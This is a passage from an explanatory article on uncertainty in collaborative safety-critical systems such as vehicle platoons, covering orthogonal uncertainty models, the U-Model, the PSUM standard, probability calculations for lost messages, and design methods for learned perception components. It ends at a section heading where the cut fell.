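# Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Collaborative AI Systems: Sensors, Learned Perception and Exchanged Information

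## What are collaborative safety-critical systems, and what can they be uncertain about?

A collaborative safety-critical system is a computer-controlled machine that works with other machines to achieve some of its goals, and that can injure people if it acts on wrong information. The usual example is a car in a platoon, which is a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speed and distance by radio. Suppose a car on a motorway sends a request to join a platoon. The leading vehicle accepts, assigns the car a place between two others, and later reports that the gap is free. But the car's software, using the car's own camera, detects an object in the gap. At least one of the report and the detection is wrong or out of date, and the car has to act before anyone can check.

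The conflict comes from *On the Use of Orthogonal Context Uncertainty Models* (Bandyszak, Kuhs and colleagues, 2018) and appears again in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues, 2021). The latter is a chapter of *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (Böhm, Broy and colleagues, 2021), a book compiled from the results of CrESt, a German research project with 22 partners from industry and science.

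Driving close together lowers air resistance, which saves fuel, and fits more vehicles onto the road. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses the car's own radar or camera to keep a set time gap to the vehicle in front. Cooperative adaptive cruise control also uses messages from other cars, so a car can respond to braking that its own sensors cannot yet detect. Cars can therefore follow more closely, but this leaves less time to correct a mistake.

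### Machines, groups and learned parts

The CrESt literature uses the term "collaborative embedded system" for a machine that can work with others towards goals it could hardly reach alone. Böhm, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, add two conditions from earlier work by Maier: each machine is useful on its own, and different organisations develop and operate the machines independently. A car in a platoon meets both conditions, because it can also drive alone and its manufacturer may have had no contact with the manufacturer of the car ahead.

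A system group is the set of machines that collaborate at a given time, and it forms during operation. When designing the system, engineers know which roles exist (leader, follower) and what kinds of machine can fill them, but not how many or which vehicles a particular platoon will include. They also do not fully know the platoon's surroundings. Böhm and colleagues call such a context open and conclude that object-recognition software must be able to output "unknown", because an unfamiliar object on the road does not prove a malfunction.

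Many of these machines contain learned components, whose behaviour an algorithm derives from example data. Engineers can write down what a conventional component must do, but they cannot do this for a component that recognises traffic signs, because nobody can list every combination of pixels and the sign it represents. They can only supply examples, and the CrESt chapter concludes that nobody can guarantee correct behaviour in every case.

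All of this applies beyond cars. The CrESt book also covers factory transport robots that assign jobs by bidding. Each robot calculates a bid from, for example, its distance to the pick-up point and its battery charge, and the group then determines the winner. A robot may be in a radio dead spot, or unable to locate itself because the factory floor no longer matches its map. In the book's adaptable factory, production modules from several lines combine to build quadrocopters to order. The harm in these settings is often a production stop, but robots that share walkways with workers can also injure people.

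### How a car joins a platoon

The joining procedure goes back to Segata, Bloessl and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting Platooning Maneuvers through IVC* (IVC stands for inter-vehicle communication). They chose the harder case, in which a car enters the middle of the platoon instead of attaching itself to the end. Slightly condensed, it runs like this:

1. The joining car discovers the platoon and sends the leader a request.
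2. The leader refuses or accepts. If it accepts, it computes a position and sends the car the identities of the two vehicles it will drive between.
3. The car approaches that position and notifies the leader when it is there.
4. The leader instructs the vehicle behind the future gap, the follower, to open it. The follower temporarily leads everything behind it, so that the rear of the platoon stays stable if it has to brake.
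5. The follower slows down and notifies the leader once there is enough space.
6. The leader tells the car to move in. The car changes lane, closes up to the vehicle ahead and confirms.
7. On the leader's command the follower closes the remaining gap and gives up its temporary role. The leader then sends all vehicles the new order.

Every vehicle broadcasts short radio messages ten times a second. The intended recipient acknowledges each message that moves the procedure forward, so the sender can notice a loss and try again.

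The leader's go-ahead in step 6 is second-hand information because it relies on the follower's notice in step 5. Between these steps, a human driver may steer into the gap. Segata and colleagues rely on the follower's radar to detect this. The measured distance jumps in a way that does not fit the manoeuvre, and it no longer matches the GPS position broadcast by the vehicle ahead. They put the detection time at 200 to 300 milliseconds. The join can continue if the intruder leaves, but the vehicles abort it if the intruder stays too long. If there is immediate danger, the platoon splits in two at once and the joining car hands control back to its driver.

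In Segata and colleagues' simulations, the joins either succeeded or ended safely, and the cars kept a minimum safety distance even at high rates of message loss. However, the researchers simulated only random losses and left congestion, where many platoons compete for the same radio channel, to later work.

### Three places where uncertainty comes in

The CrESt chapter sorts uncertainty by where it arises, starting with perception. Sensors are imprecise, and a dirty lens makes a camera less precise. Delay also adds error. If the joining car closes on the gap at 5 metres per second, a lag of 0.2 seconds between sensor and computer makes the measured distance wrong by a metre, even if the reading was perfect when taken.

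Learned components form the next category. The joining car has to know the current speed limit, and it may get this from a component that reads signs in the camera image. Rain or low sun makes a misreading more likely. So does driving outside the component's target application scope, meaning the conditions for which engineers built and tested it: a component trained on German signs is a poor guide in New York. (Uncertainty wrappers, pieces of software around such a component, estimate this kind of error from outside.)

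The remaining category is exchanged information. An electric car that wants to join might send the leader its goal of reaching the next charging station. If the leader has a combustion engine and its software contains no concept of a charging station, the leader can't use the message, even if the message arrives intact. CrESt researchers built EURECA, a scheme for classifying such misunderstandings.

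This last category is narrower than its name suggests. The chapter ties it to how partners represent information, so a message that never arrives does not clearly fit any of the three categories, although it matters a great deal to the join. The chapter does mention communication failure elsewhere, as a possible cause of messages that a vehicle cannot interpret.

Real situations also mix these categories. Bandyszak and colleagues list sensor imprecision, communication failures and the other vehicles' unclear intentions as possible causes of the disagreement about the gap. The 2021 chapter adds a misbehaving learned component. Each of these causes would appear in the joining car's data the same way, as two inputs that disagree.

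### Chance and missing knowledge

An older division separates uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, and further information does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of someone who is equally unsure whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but nothing can settle the result of the toss in advance.

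Sensors, learned components and exchanged information can each introduce both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Random noise in a radar reading is aleatory, while an unnoticed dirty lens is closer to epistemic uncertainty, since an inspection would reveal it. A learned component can have both kinds, because fog can make a free gap and an occupied one look alike, and the training data may have contained few foggy scenes. The chapter calls its third source, exchanged information, "epistemic runtime uncertainty", and the label fits when partners use clashing vocabularies. But a partner's message may also contain a position from a noisy GPS receiver, which passes one car's aleatory sensor error to another even when both cars understand the message.

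The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when a system measures only one feature but separate cleanly when it measures a second. In the platoon, a dark car and a shadow on the road may look the same in a camera image, and this confusion is aleatory for software that has only the camera. Adding a radar distance measurement can remove much of it. However, the software needs more data to learn with both features, so epistemic uncertainty is higher until that data is available. An engineer who accepts an uncertainty as aleatory should state which sensors that classification assumes.

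Some engineers distinguish more than two kinds of uncertainty. Gansch and Adee, of the car supplier Bosch, add ontological uncertainty, which arises because the model is incomplete. *Uncertainty Classification*, a page in a TU Delft course book, lists error as a third type. Ontological uncertainty matters in open contexts because more images of cars and trucks do not help with an object for which the software has no category.

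### From doubtful information to harm

The CrESt chapter uses a small conceptual model to connect these sources with accidents. A source provides information, and an agent, meaning whatever acts on the information, processes it in a particular scenario. Some cause makes the information uncertain, and in that scenario the uncertainty creates a risk, which has a likelihood and an impact.

In the disputed join, the sources are the leader's radio message and the camera with its learned component. The information is the state of the gap, and the agent is the joining car's cruise-control software. The cause might be a smeared lens, and the risk is a collision if the car moves into an occupied gap. The scenario matters because the same smeared lens does little harm while the car stays in its own lane with nobody near it. Bandyszak and colleagues describe this uncertainty as event-triggered because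 it can only occur when a vehicle wants to join.

The model allows two remedies. The first is to reduce the uncertainty. For example, the joining car could compare the camera image with its radar or wait for a few more images. The second is to leave the uncertainty as it is and reduce the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. The car could abort the join and stay in its lane or, as Segata and colleagues suggest for failed joins, join the end of the platoon, where it needs no gap.

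The second remedy is mostly a safe default for the joining car, because wrongly trusting "occupied" wastes some fuel, while wrongly trusting "free" can cause a crash. The CrESt model also counts the wasted fuel, since it includes economic loss in risk. But if the car gives up without telling the leader, the leader can be left waiting for a confirmation that never comes, with a gap open in the middle of the platoon. The fallback therefore needs its own protocol. Bandyszak and colleagues identify this deadlock and point to timeouts as a way to resolve it.

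A system needs a numerical estimate of uncertainty to choose between the remedies without a human. The chapter therefore includes quantification among its concepts and describes automated handling as dependent on it.

### Unclear requirements are a different problem

Engineers also speak of uncertainty when they do not yet know what a system should do. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng, 2012) distinguishes this from uncertainty during operation. In one of its examples, a car's specification requires the cruise control to switch off and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance, but does not mention whether the lane-keeping function should continue steering. Engineers have to decide this before the car is on the road, because sensor data cannot settle it.

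Uncertainty at run time concerns the state of the world or of the system itself. Ramirez and colleagues define uncertainty as incomplete or inconsistent knowledge that leaves a system unable to tell which of several possible states is the true one. For example, a system may be unable to tell whether a gap is free or occupied. When this happens because two values for the same property disagree, they call the problem inconsistency. They also describe simulations in which noisy sensors left a car unable to determine its speed and its distance to another vehicle, and in some scenarios the two collided.

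A question that a team leaves open during design can become a problem at run time. If nobody specified what a joining car should do when its camera data conflicts with information from the leader, the car will have no specified response when this happens in traffic. The CrESt chapter focuses on run-time uncertainty but recommends that engineers address it during design, for example by recording expected uncertainties in separate diagrams called orthogonal uncertainty models.

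### When a stated probability can be trusted

Suppose the joining car's software now estimates that the gap is free with probability 0.9. This estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If the software gives the figure 0.9 in 1,000 joins and the gap is free in about 900 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. If the gap is free in only 700, the software is overconfident, and a car that changes lane whenever the figure reaches 0.9 will meet 300 occupied gaps where its designers had planned for 100.

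A single mistake is weak evidence of poor calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that gave the wrong label "typewriter keyboard" with a certainty of about 83 per cent. A perfectly calibrated classifier would also be wrong in roughly one in six predictions made with that certainty. Checking whether a classifier's stated certainty matches how often it is right therefore requires many predictions.

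Good calibration is not enough either, because a figure that is right on average can be wrong for the conditions the car is in. If 500 of the 1,000 joins took place in dry weather, with 490 free gaps, and 500 in rain, with 410, then 900 gaps were free in total and the figure of 0.9 is exactly right on average. In rain, however, only 82 per cent of the gaps were free. A car changing lanes in the rain needs that figure, because it will meet an occupied gap almost twice as often as it would if 0.9 were correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case.

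## How are expected uncertainties recorded and assessed at the design stage?

A car can use a separate uncertainty estimate for rain only if its designers expected rain to matter. So during design, engineers record the uncertainties they expect, link each one to the parts of the system it affects, and estimate how much harm it could do. The CrESt researchers record uncertainties in orthogonal uncertainty models, which are separate diagrams linked to all the other design diagrams. They estimate harm by attaching probabilities to a model of the traffic scenario.

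### Why notes on individual diagrams fail

Engineers usually describe a system such as cooperative cruise control with three kinds of diagram. Structural diagrams show the system's parts, such as the camera, radio and steering unit, and how they are connected. Functional diagrams show what the software computes and which data pass between functions. Behavioural diagrams show the states the system can be in, such as "waiting for gap", and the events that move it between states.

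The simplest way to record an uncertainty is to attach a note to the element it concerns. If a car's camera may fail, for example, the structural diagram needs a note at the connection between the camera and cruise control, where data may arrive corrupted or not at all. The functional diagram needs one because the lane-change function uses the camera data, and the behavioural diagram needs one because the car may get stuck in a state or leave it too early. The engineer has now recorded the same uncertainty three times, and if a colleague later changes the camera but corrects only two of the notes, the design will be inconsistent.

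Scattered notes are also hard to follow, because the cause of an uncertainty may appear in one diagram and its effect in another, with nothing to connect them. The chapter on uncertainty in the CrESt book edited by Böhm and colleagues adds that such notes make it difficult to record how one uncertainty affects another. Manufacturers that sell many variants of one product have a similar problem, since an optional feature also appears in every diagram, and some of them keep the options in a separate model. The CrESt researchers borrowed this idea for uncertainties, and they call the new diagram "orthogonal" because it cuts across all the existing ones.

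### The elements of an orthogonal uncertainty model

The table lists the elements of the modelling language, with examples from the disputed gap, where the leader reports that the gap is free, but the joining car's camera software detects an object in it. The radar check is an invented example of a mitigation.

| Element | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A name that groups all the related entries | Inconsistent information about the gap |
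| Rationale | A root cause | Camera failure |
| Activation condition | A condition under which the uncertainty can become active in operation | The car has asked to join |
| Observation point | The place where the uncertainty is present and the system can detect it | The gap information |
| Effect | A consequence for the system or its surroundings | The car cannot complete the join safely |
| Mitigation | A part of the design that prevents or counteracts the uncertainty | A radar check before the lane change |
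| "Causes" | One uncertainty can produce another | Inaccurate object recognition produces the disagreement |
| "Amplifies" | One uncertainty can prolong the effects of another and make it harder to mitigate | Not knowing how many vehicles are in the platoon makes the disagreement worse |

Rationales and activation conditions combine in a small tree of ANDs and ORs. For the disputed gap, the tree might be "(the camera has failed OR the learned component has misread the image) AND the car is trying to join".

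The uncertainty model shows effects and mitigations as arrows, not boxes. An effect is an arrow from the uncertainty to an existing element of another diagram, such as the lane-change function. A mitigation is an arrow from a function in another diagram to the uncertainty it deals with. A reviewer can therefore look for uncertainties with no mitigation arrow, which would be tedious with notes spread over dozens of diagrams.

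### Building the model for the disputed gap

Bandyszak and colleagues began their 2018 workshop paper with a table of six entries, and most of the later diagram comes from it. The *kind* of uncertainty is "environment" and "content", because both the state of the road and the content of the leader's message are uncertain. The *sources* are the other vehicles' intentions, imprecise sensors and communication failures. The *locality*, later renamed observation point, is the gap information from the leader and the car's own object recognition. The *effect* is that the car cannot change lanes, and the *risk* is high. The *occurrence pattern* is aperiodic, since the problem arises only when a car tries to join.

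The next step links these entries to the three kinds of diagram. In the structural diagram, the two localities attach to the connections that bring data into the cruise control, one from the camera and one from the radio network. Sensor imprecision attaches to the camera and the radar, and communication failure attaches to the radio network. In the functional diagram, the effect attaches to the function "Control Lane Change", and unclear intentions attach to a gap that opens late. Bandyszak and colleagues consider unclear intentions especially important when the cars run software from different manufacturers.

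The behavioural diagrams are state machines that follow the joining procedure of Segata and colleagues. In these diagrams, the effect of the uncertainty is to block the joining car's "change lane" action, which can also leave the leader in a deadlock. The occurrence pattern is linked to the transition where the car detects a platoon and sends its request. The uncertainty only has to be described once, because every link starts from the same entry.

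In 2018 the researchers had no notation of their own, so they drew the model with requirements diagrams from SysML, a standard diagram language for systems engineering. The 2021 chapter uses a dedicated notation and adds a second uncertainty, that the receiver cannot interpret a message from another vehicle. Its rationales are radio network failure or clashing vocabularies, and it affects the function that checks whether the joining car's goals suit the platoon. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Modeling*, a project poster by Bandyszak, Daun and Weyer with much the same figure, connects the two uncertainties with an "amplifies" relation.

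The list of causes changed between the 2018 table and the 2021 figure. In the table, communication failures and the other vehicles' intentions could explain the disagreement about the gap. The figure gives only two causes, a failed camera and a misbehaving learned component, both in the joining car. An engineer working from this figure alone would look for the fault in that car, and might never check whether the leader's report was out of date because a driver had steered into the gap after the follower declared it open. The figure is a simplified illustration, but a full-sized model would have the same weakness wherever its list of causes was incomplete.

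### What the evaluations could show

The full description of the language appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* in July 2020. Bandyszak, Daun and colleagues (2022) summarize that article in *Orthogonal Uncertainty Model* and report applying the method to one industrial case study from factory automation. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2018) describes an earlier demonstration with a fleet of transport robots in a production plant.

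A talk by Daun and Wolf (2020), in *Dealing with Dynamics and Uncertainty in Open Contexts*, also uses a factory example. A customer orders an individual product, and the factory has to determine which machines could make it together. Often several sequences of steps would work, and more than one machine can do the same step. Wolf, of Siemens, showed an uncertainty model linked to the diagrams of the production steps and of the machines' functions.

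These applications show that one notation can express uncertainties from quite different fields, and the poster concludes only that the results "indicate applicability". They do not show that engineers who use the notation find more uncertainties, make fewer mistakes or build safer systems. Showing that would require a comparison, for example between two teams that analyse the same system, one with an orthogonal model and one with notes on the system's diagrams. The method's developers presented the applications, so it is still unclear how well other engineers could use it.

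### Starting from beliefs or from goals

*Understanding Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Selic and colleagues, 2016) organises the same information differently, starting with who is uncertain. In its "U-Model", a *belief agent*, which can be a person, a team or a computer, makes a *belief statement*. The statement may rest on *evidence*, and an *indeterminacy source* is whatever prevents the agent from being sure. A *measurement* gives the agent's degree of confidence.

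Zhang and colleagues use a videoconferencing system as their running example. Test engineers state that it connects to another system 70 per cent of the time. Their evidence is 100 test runs from the past week, and one indeterminacy source is a user who enters an incomplete number. The 70 per cent figure describes the engineers' confidence and can be badly wrong. As an example of misplaced confidence, Zhang and colleagues note that many people were once certain that the Earth was flat.

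For the disputed gap, the U-Model would contain two belief agents with contradictory statements. The leader believes the gap is free, based on the follower's notice, and the joining car believes it is occupied, based on a camera image. An orthogonal model groups both under "inconsistent context information". The U-Model is better suited to assessing which statement deserves more trust, because it keeps the evidence and degree of confidence for each one separate.

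The orthogonal model covers what engineers do about an uncertainty better than the U-Model does. Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying uncertainty representation*, sorted the features of such models into thirteen categories. The orthogonal model covers five of them and the U-Model eight, but those five include mitigation, which the U-Model lacks. Mäkelburg and colleagues describe mitigation as a way to prevent uncertainties from arising. The 2021 definition is broader and also includes functions that limit the damage once an uncertainty has occurred.

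Goal-based methods begin with what the system should achieve. In KAOS, a method for analysing requirements, engineers break a goal into smaller goals and record the obstacles that could prevent each one. Some researchers record uncertainties as obstacles. Others add "claims", which are assumptions that may turn out to be false, and record how each claim affects the goals. For the join, the goal might be to enter the gap without a collision, and an obstacle might be that the gap is occupied although the leader reports it free. A claim would be that the follower's notice is still true when the car changes lane. Engineers who record this claim would identify the possibility of an out-of-date report, which is missing from the 2021 figure.

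However, a goal model does not show which connection carries the doubtful data or in which state the car gets stuck. Bandyszak and colleagues knew of no earlier method that explicitly traced an uncertainty through several kinds of design document, so they built one. Engineers can combine the approaches, using a goal model to find uncertainties and an orthogonal model to connect them to the design.

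### A shared standard, and learned components

*Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024) draws on both the U-Model and the orthogonal model. It is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), the industry body behind SysML. Zhang's institute, Simula Research Laboratory, was among the organisations that submitted it, and the University of Duisburg-Essen contributed to it. Most of PSUM's vocabulary comes from the U-Model, but a tool can conform at a lower level that leaves out beliefs.

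One of the standard's examples closely resembles the disputed gap. A car has two sensors, such as a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and only one detects an obstacle ahead. The model includes an aleatory uncertainty for each sensor's imprecision and an epistemic uncertainty for the contradiction between the sensors. More information could only partly reduce the epistemic uncertainty, because the sensors would remain imprecise.

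The example breaks the standard's own rule that aleatory uncertainty is always irreducible. It classes the two sensor uncertainties as aleatory but also as partially reducible, on the grounds that more sensors would help. Software that enforced the rule would reject the example. A fixed rule will always misclassify some cases, because the boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on which sensors an engineer assumes.

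Design languages have been slow to adopt any of this. The OMG issue tracker entry *Add capability to specify accuracy, uncertainty or tolerance for numerical values* (2023) records that SysML v2, as submitted, did not meet a requirement to express how accurate a number is. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) proposes an extension that adds the PSUM concepts to the language.

Neither the orthogonal model nor PSUM treats learned components as a special case. An engineer can enter "misbehaviour of data-driven component" as a cause, but the notation does not distinguish it from a cause such as a broken cable. Mäkelburg and colleagues extend PSUM by assigning each uncertainty to a type of component, with machine-learning models as one of the types. They also mark whether a component acts autonomously. They argue that an uncertainty model that does not distinguish the components gives little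 guidance on remedies, because engineers can often reduce sensor noise by calibration or filtering, while irregular timing in a computer calls for better scheduling.

They also found inconsistent terminology, with nine definitions under five names for the *location* of an uncertainty alone. Two suppliers may therefore both deliver an uncertainty model but mean different things by the same word, which is a problem when their cars have to drive in one platoon.

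### From a diagram to a probability

An orthogonal model can show that a disputed gap may lead to a failed join, but not how often this will happen. Engineers need that frequency to decide how much effort a mitigation deserves. The CrESt chapter therefore adds a formal calculation that combines a scenario, a model of how the vehicles behave when signals go wrong, and a criterion for judging the outcome.

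Traffic sequence charts describe the scenario as a series of small pictures of the road. Each picture covers a period of time and states which conditions must hold throughout it and which must hold only at some point in it. The periods follow each other without a break. In the chapter's example, a car joins the end of a platoon. In the first period, the car is far away. In the second, it sends a request as it comes closer, and the last vehicle answers. In the third, it joins, and in the fourth, it drives as part of the platoon.

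Separate modules, not the chart, describe how a vehicle works inside. Engineers can swap these modules to test two versions of the cruise control in the same scenario, or to replace a rough model with a more detailed one as the design matures.

Uncertainty enters through these modules, where engineers attach probabilities to three kinds of fault:

- A *lost* signal never arrives. The model gives each message a probability of loss, such as 0.05.
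- A *late* signal arrives after a random delay. The model gives a probability distribution for the length of the delay.
- A *distorted* signal arrives with the wrong content, for example a position that is a metre off. The model gives a distribution for the size of the error.

Delay and distortion can affect both single events, such as a message, and continuous processes, such as the tracking of a moving car. Only single events can go missing completely. Delays in a continuous process need a more complicated distribution, because they can stretch or compress time.

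The modules are usually hybrid automata. These are state machines in which quantities such as speed and distance change continuously while the machine stays in one state. Adding probabilities turns them into probabilistic hybrid automata, and engineers can then ask, for example, how likely the joining car is to come within two metres of another vehicle.

### An example with four messages

Suppose a simplified join needs four messages, and the radio loses each of them with probability 0.05. If the losses are independent, all four arrive with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815. The chance that at least one goes missing is therefore

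1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, or 18.5 per cent.

Now let the sender repeat each lost message once. A message fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of the four messages fails is then

1 − 0.9975⁴ ≈ 0.010, or about 1 per cent.

One retry makes the problem about 18 times rarer if the two attempts fail independently, but radio losses often come in bursts. If a lorry blocks the signal or many platoons compete for the same channel, the cause of the first loss will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

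Let *q* be the probability that the retry fails when the first attempt has failed. Each message then fails with probability 0.05 × *q*, and the chance that at least one of four fails is 1 − (1 − 0.05*q*)⁴. With independent losses, *q* is 0.05. If a burst always outlasts the retry, *q* is 1 and the chance is 18.5 per cent, the same as without a retry.

How long the sender waits decides where between these extremes the system lands. Assume that the radio loses everything during a burst, that bursts last half a second on average, and that they take up 5 per cent of the time. If the length of the bursts and of the pauses between them varies randomly (with an exponential distribution), the probability that the radio is still in a burst *t* seconds after a loss is

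*q* = 0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−*t*/0.475).

The four messages themselves are far enough apart in this example for separate bursts to affect them.

| Strategy | Chance that the retry fails too (*q*) | Chance that at least one of four messages fails |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | – | 18.5% |
| Retry after 0.1 s | 82% | 15.4% |
| Retry after 1 s | 17% | 3.3% |
| Retry after 2 s | 6% | 1.3% |
| Retry with independent losses | 5% | 1.0% |

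A quick retry achieves almost nothing here. Waiting two seconds before retrying recovers most of the benefit, but a car closing on the gap at 5 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. The designers might do better with a second radio channel that does not fail at the same times as the first.

Bursts can improve some figures. If a single burst covered the whole join, all four messages would either arrive or be lost together, and without any retries the chance of losing at least one would be 5 per cent instead of 18.5. Designers therefore need to know how long bursts last compared with the whole procedure, which an average loss rate does not show. The simulations by Segata and colleagues do not settle this for the joining procedure because they use purely random losses.

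If the car stays in its lane whenever an expected message fails to arrive, the 18.5 per cent is a rate of delayed or abandoned joins, not collisions. To estimate the risk of a collision, the model must also include what the vehicles do after a message fails to arrive.

### Exact calculation or repeated simulation

The four-message example fits on one line, but a complete join does not. The CrESt chapter offers two ways to analyse a larger model.

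*Probabilistic model checking* directly calculates the probability of an outcome, even an extremely rare one, by covering all the ways the modelled system can behave. However, the number of states to cover grows quickly with the size of the system. The joining car's state diagram on the CrESt poster has five states. Eight vehicles with five states each have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, before the model includes their positions, speeds and messages in transit. The chapter therefore recommends the method mainly for small systems.

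*Repeated simulation*, which the chapter calls stochastic model checking, runs the scenario many times. Each run randomly draws which messages are lost, how long the delays are and how large the errors are, then checks the outcome. This method can handle much larger models, but it only estimates the answer. In the example without retries, the failure rate estimated from 10,000 simulated joins would be within about 0.8 percentage points of 18.5 per cent, 19 times out of 20.

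Ten thousand simulation runs are enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but too few for a rare one. If none of the 10,000 runs produces a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To estimate a collision rate of one in a million with a typical error of a tenth of that rate, engineers would need around 100 million runs. A reasonable compromise is to simulate the whole platoon for common problems and apply model checking to a small, critical part, such as the exchange of messages between leader, follower and joining car.

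Neither method can correct the assumptions in the model. If the model assumes that losses are independent, a model checker will calculate a failure rate of almost exactly 1 per cent for the quick retry, but in the burst example the real rate would be 15 per cent.

### Comparing designs that contain learned components

The methods described so far start from an existing design. Engineers who use learned components have to decide earlier how to arrange them, so that an uncertain output from one disrupts the others as little as possible. In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser propose a method for making this decision, MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design).

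MUDD turns the design into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Every learned component receives two extra inputs, one for epistemic uncertainty and one for random disturbances in its surroundings. To keep the tables small, Serban and colleagues allow only two values, low and high.

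They compared two designs for a self-driving car's perception. Both contain three learned components, which detect objects, estimate distances and assign each pixel of the image to a class such as road or car. In the *end-to-end* design, the three share one base network and engineers train them together, so a single epistemic uncertainty affects them all. In the *component-based* design, each has its own network and its own epistemic uncertainty. In both designs, the car uses the results to plan its next manoeuvre.

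Serban and colleagues trained both designs on a collection of street images and measured each component's uncertainty on test data. For each component, they found the lowest uncertainty at which it made a mistake and counted everything above that as high. Many correct answers therefore also count as highly uncertain. They chose this threshold deliberately, because a safety-critical system should avoid uncertain decisions even when they happen to be right.

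If a strong random disturbance affects the distance estimates, the chance that planning becomes highly uncertain, calculated from the published tables, is about 40 per cent for the end-to-end design and 31 per cent for the component-based one. This fits the difference of roughly 10 per cent that Serban and colleagues report. When they varied how strongly the disturbance affects the distance estimates, the component-based design did better up to a probability of about 0.7, and the end-to-end design did better above it. With high epistemic uncertainty everywhere, the end-to-end design became the better one at a lower probability. Serban and colleagues consider low epistemic uncertainty more realistic because more training data can reduce it, but this is optimistic for open roads, where unfamiliar objects keep appearing.

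The ranking also depends on numbers that nobody measured. For the component-based design, the planning table assumes that each highly uncertain component adds about a third to the probability that planning is highly uncertain. If one such component were enough to make planning highly uncertain, the figure for this design would rise from 31 to about 74 per cent, above the 40 per cent in the end-to-end table. An engineer who uses MUDD should therefore vary such assumed entries before choosing a design, which the method makes easy.

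MUDD would be harder to apply to a platoon because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops, and a platoon has many. For example, the follower brakes to make room, the joining car reacts to the follower, and the follower reacts in turn. Serban and colleagues note this limit and leave it to later work.

### Uncertainties that nobody thought of

All these methods share the weakness that a model contains only what its authors thought of. Ramirez and colleagues write that people often cannot anticipate every condition that an adaptive system will meet. Automatic checks help only a little. The CrESt tool for drawing orthogonal models checks for missing elements, so it can detect an uncertainty without a cause but not one that nobody drew. The U-Model has a category for "unknown unknowns", sources of doubt of which the belief agent is unaware, but by definition the agent cannot fill it in without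 help.

Supporters can reply that a structured model at least makes people think of more uncertainties. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two industrial projects, an automated warehouse and a sports application. When they worked through the existing requirements with the U-Model, they found on average 61.5 per cent more uncertainties than the original specifications contained. This is better evidence than the orthogonal model has, but the researchers applied their own method, and a careful second reading without any model might also have found many of the extra uncertainties. The percentage also does not show how many were still missing.

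The extra effort seems manageable. *Uncertainty-Wise Cyber-Physical System test modeling* (2019) reports that a related method, which adds uncertainty to the models engineers use for testing, took 18.5 per cent more modelling time on average. The method could express every uncertainty the researchers had identified in four case studies, but this result again does not cover uncertainties they had not identified.

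At the observation point, the joining car can detect that the leader's report and its own camera disagree, even if the model omits the real cause. If its designers have programmed it to stay in its lane whenever the two disagree, it will do so whether the cause is a smeared lens, an outdated message or a fault nobody has seen before. Engineers can therefore protect the car against some unknown causes, provided that those causes lead to a disagreement the engineers expected.

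This protection fails when both sources make the same mistake. If the follower and the joining car both fail to detect a motorcycle in the dark, their information agrees and the car has no discrepancy to react to. The calculated risk also leaves out this case unless somebody entered it, because any cause missing from the model is treated as having zero probability.

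## How is sensor imprecision expressed in numbers?

Engineers who model a distorted signal at the design stage need to know how large the distortion usually is. For a sensor, they can find out by repeatedly measuring something whose true value they already know. They describe each result with the measurement equation:

reading = true value + error

A sensor's error is the sum of its *bias*, which is the same in every reading, and *random noise*, which changes from one reading to the next and averages out to zero. If a radar measures a 20-metre gap many times and the readings average 20.3 metres, its bias is 0.3 metres, and the scatter around 20.3 metres is noise. The *variance* is the average squared difference between the readings and their mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to interpret because it is in metres, like the readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution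 (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about 68 per cent of readings lie within 0.5 metres of the mean and about 95 per cent within 1 metre.

Delay, missed detections and bad weather also cause errors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. This helps with repairs. For calculations, the error's behavior over time matters more, because a bent bracket and a wrong constant in the software can produce the same bias.

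| Error | Camera | Radar | Lidar | Satellite positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | An object's outline shifts by a pixel between images | Distance comes in steps, direction is coarse | Centimetres of scatter on solid surfaces | The position wanders while the car stands still |
| Bias | Wrong assumption about an object's size | Crooked mounting | Crooked mounting | Signals reflected by buildings |
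| Delay | Exposure and image processing | Signal processing | Time for one full rotation | Age of a position when a partner receives it |
| Missed or false detections | Dark car at night | Ghost objects caused by reflections | Room behind a window instead of the glass | No position in a tunnel |
| Degradation | Glare, fog, dirty lens | Water or dirt on the cover | Fog, rain, dirty window | Buildings or trees hide satellites |

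### Measured errors

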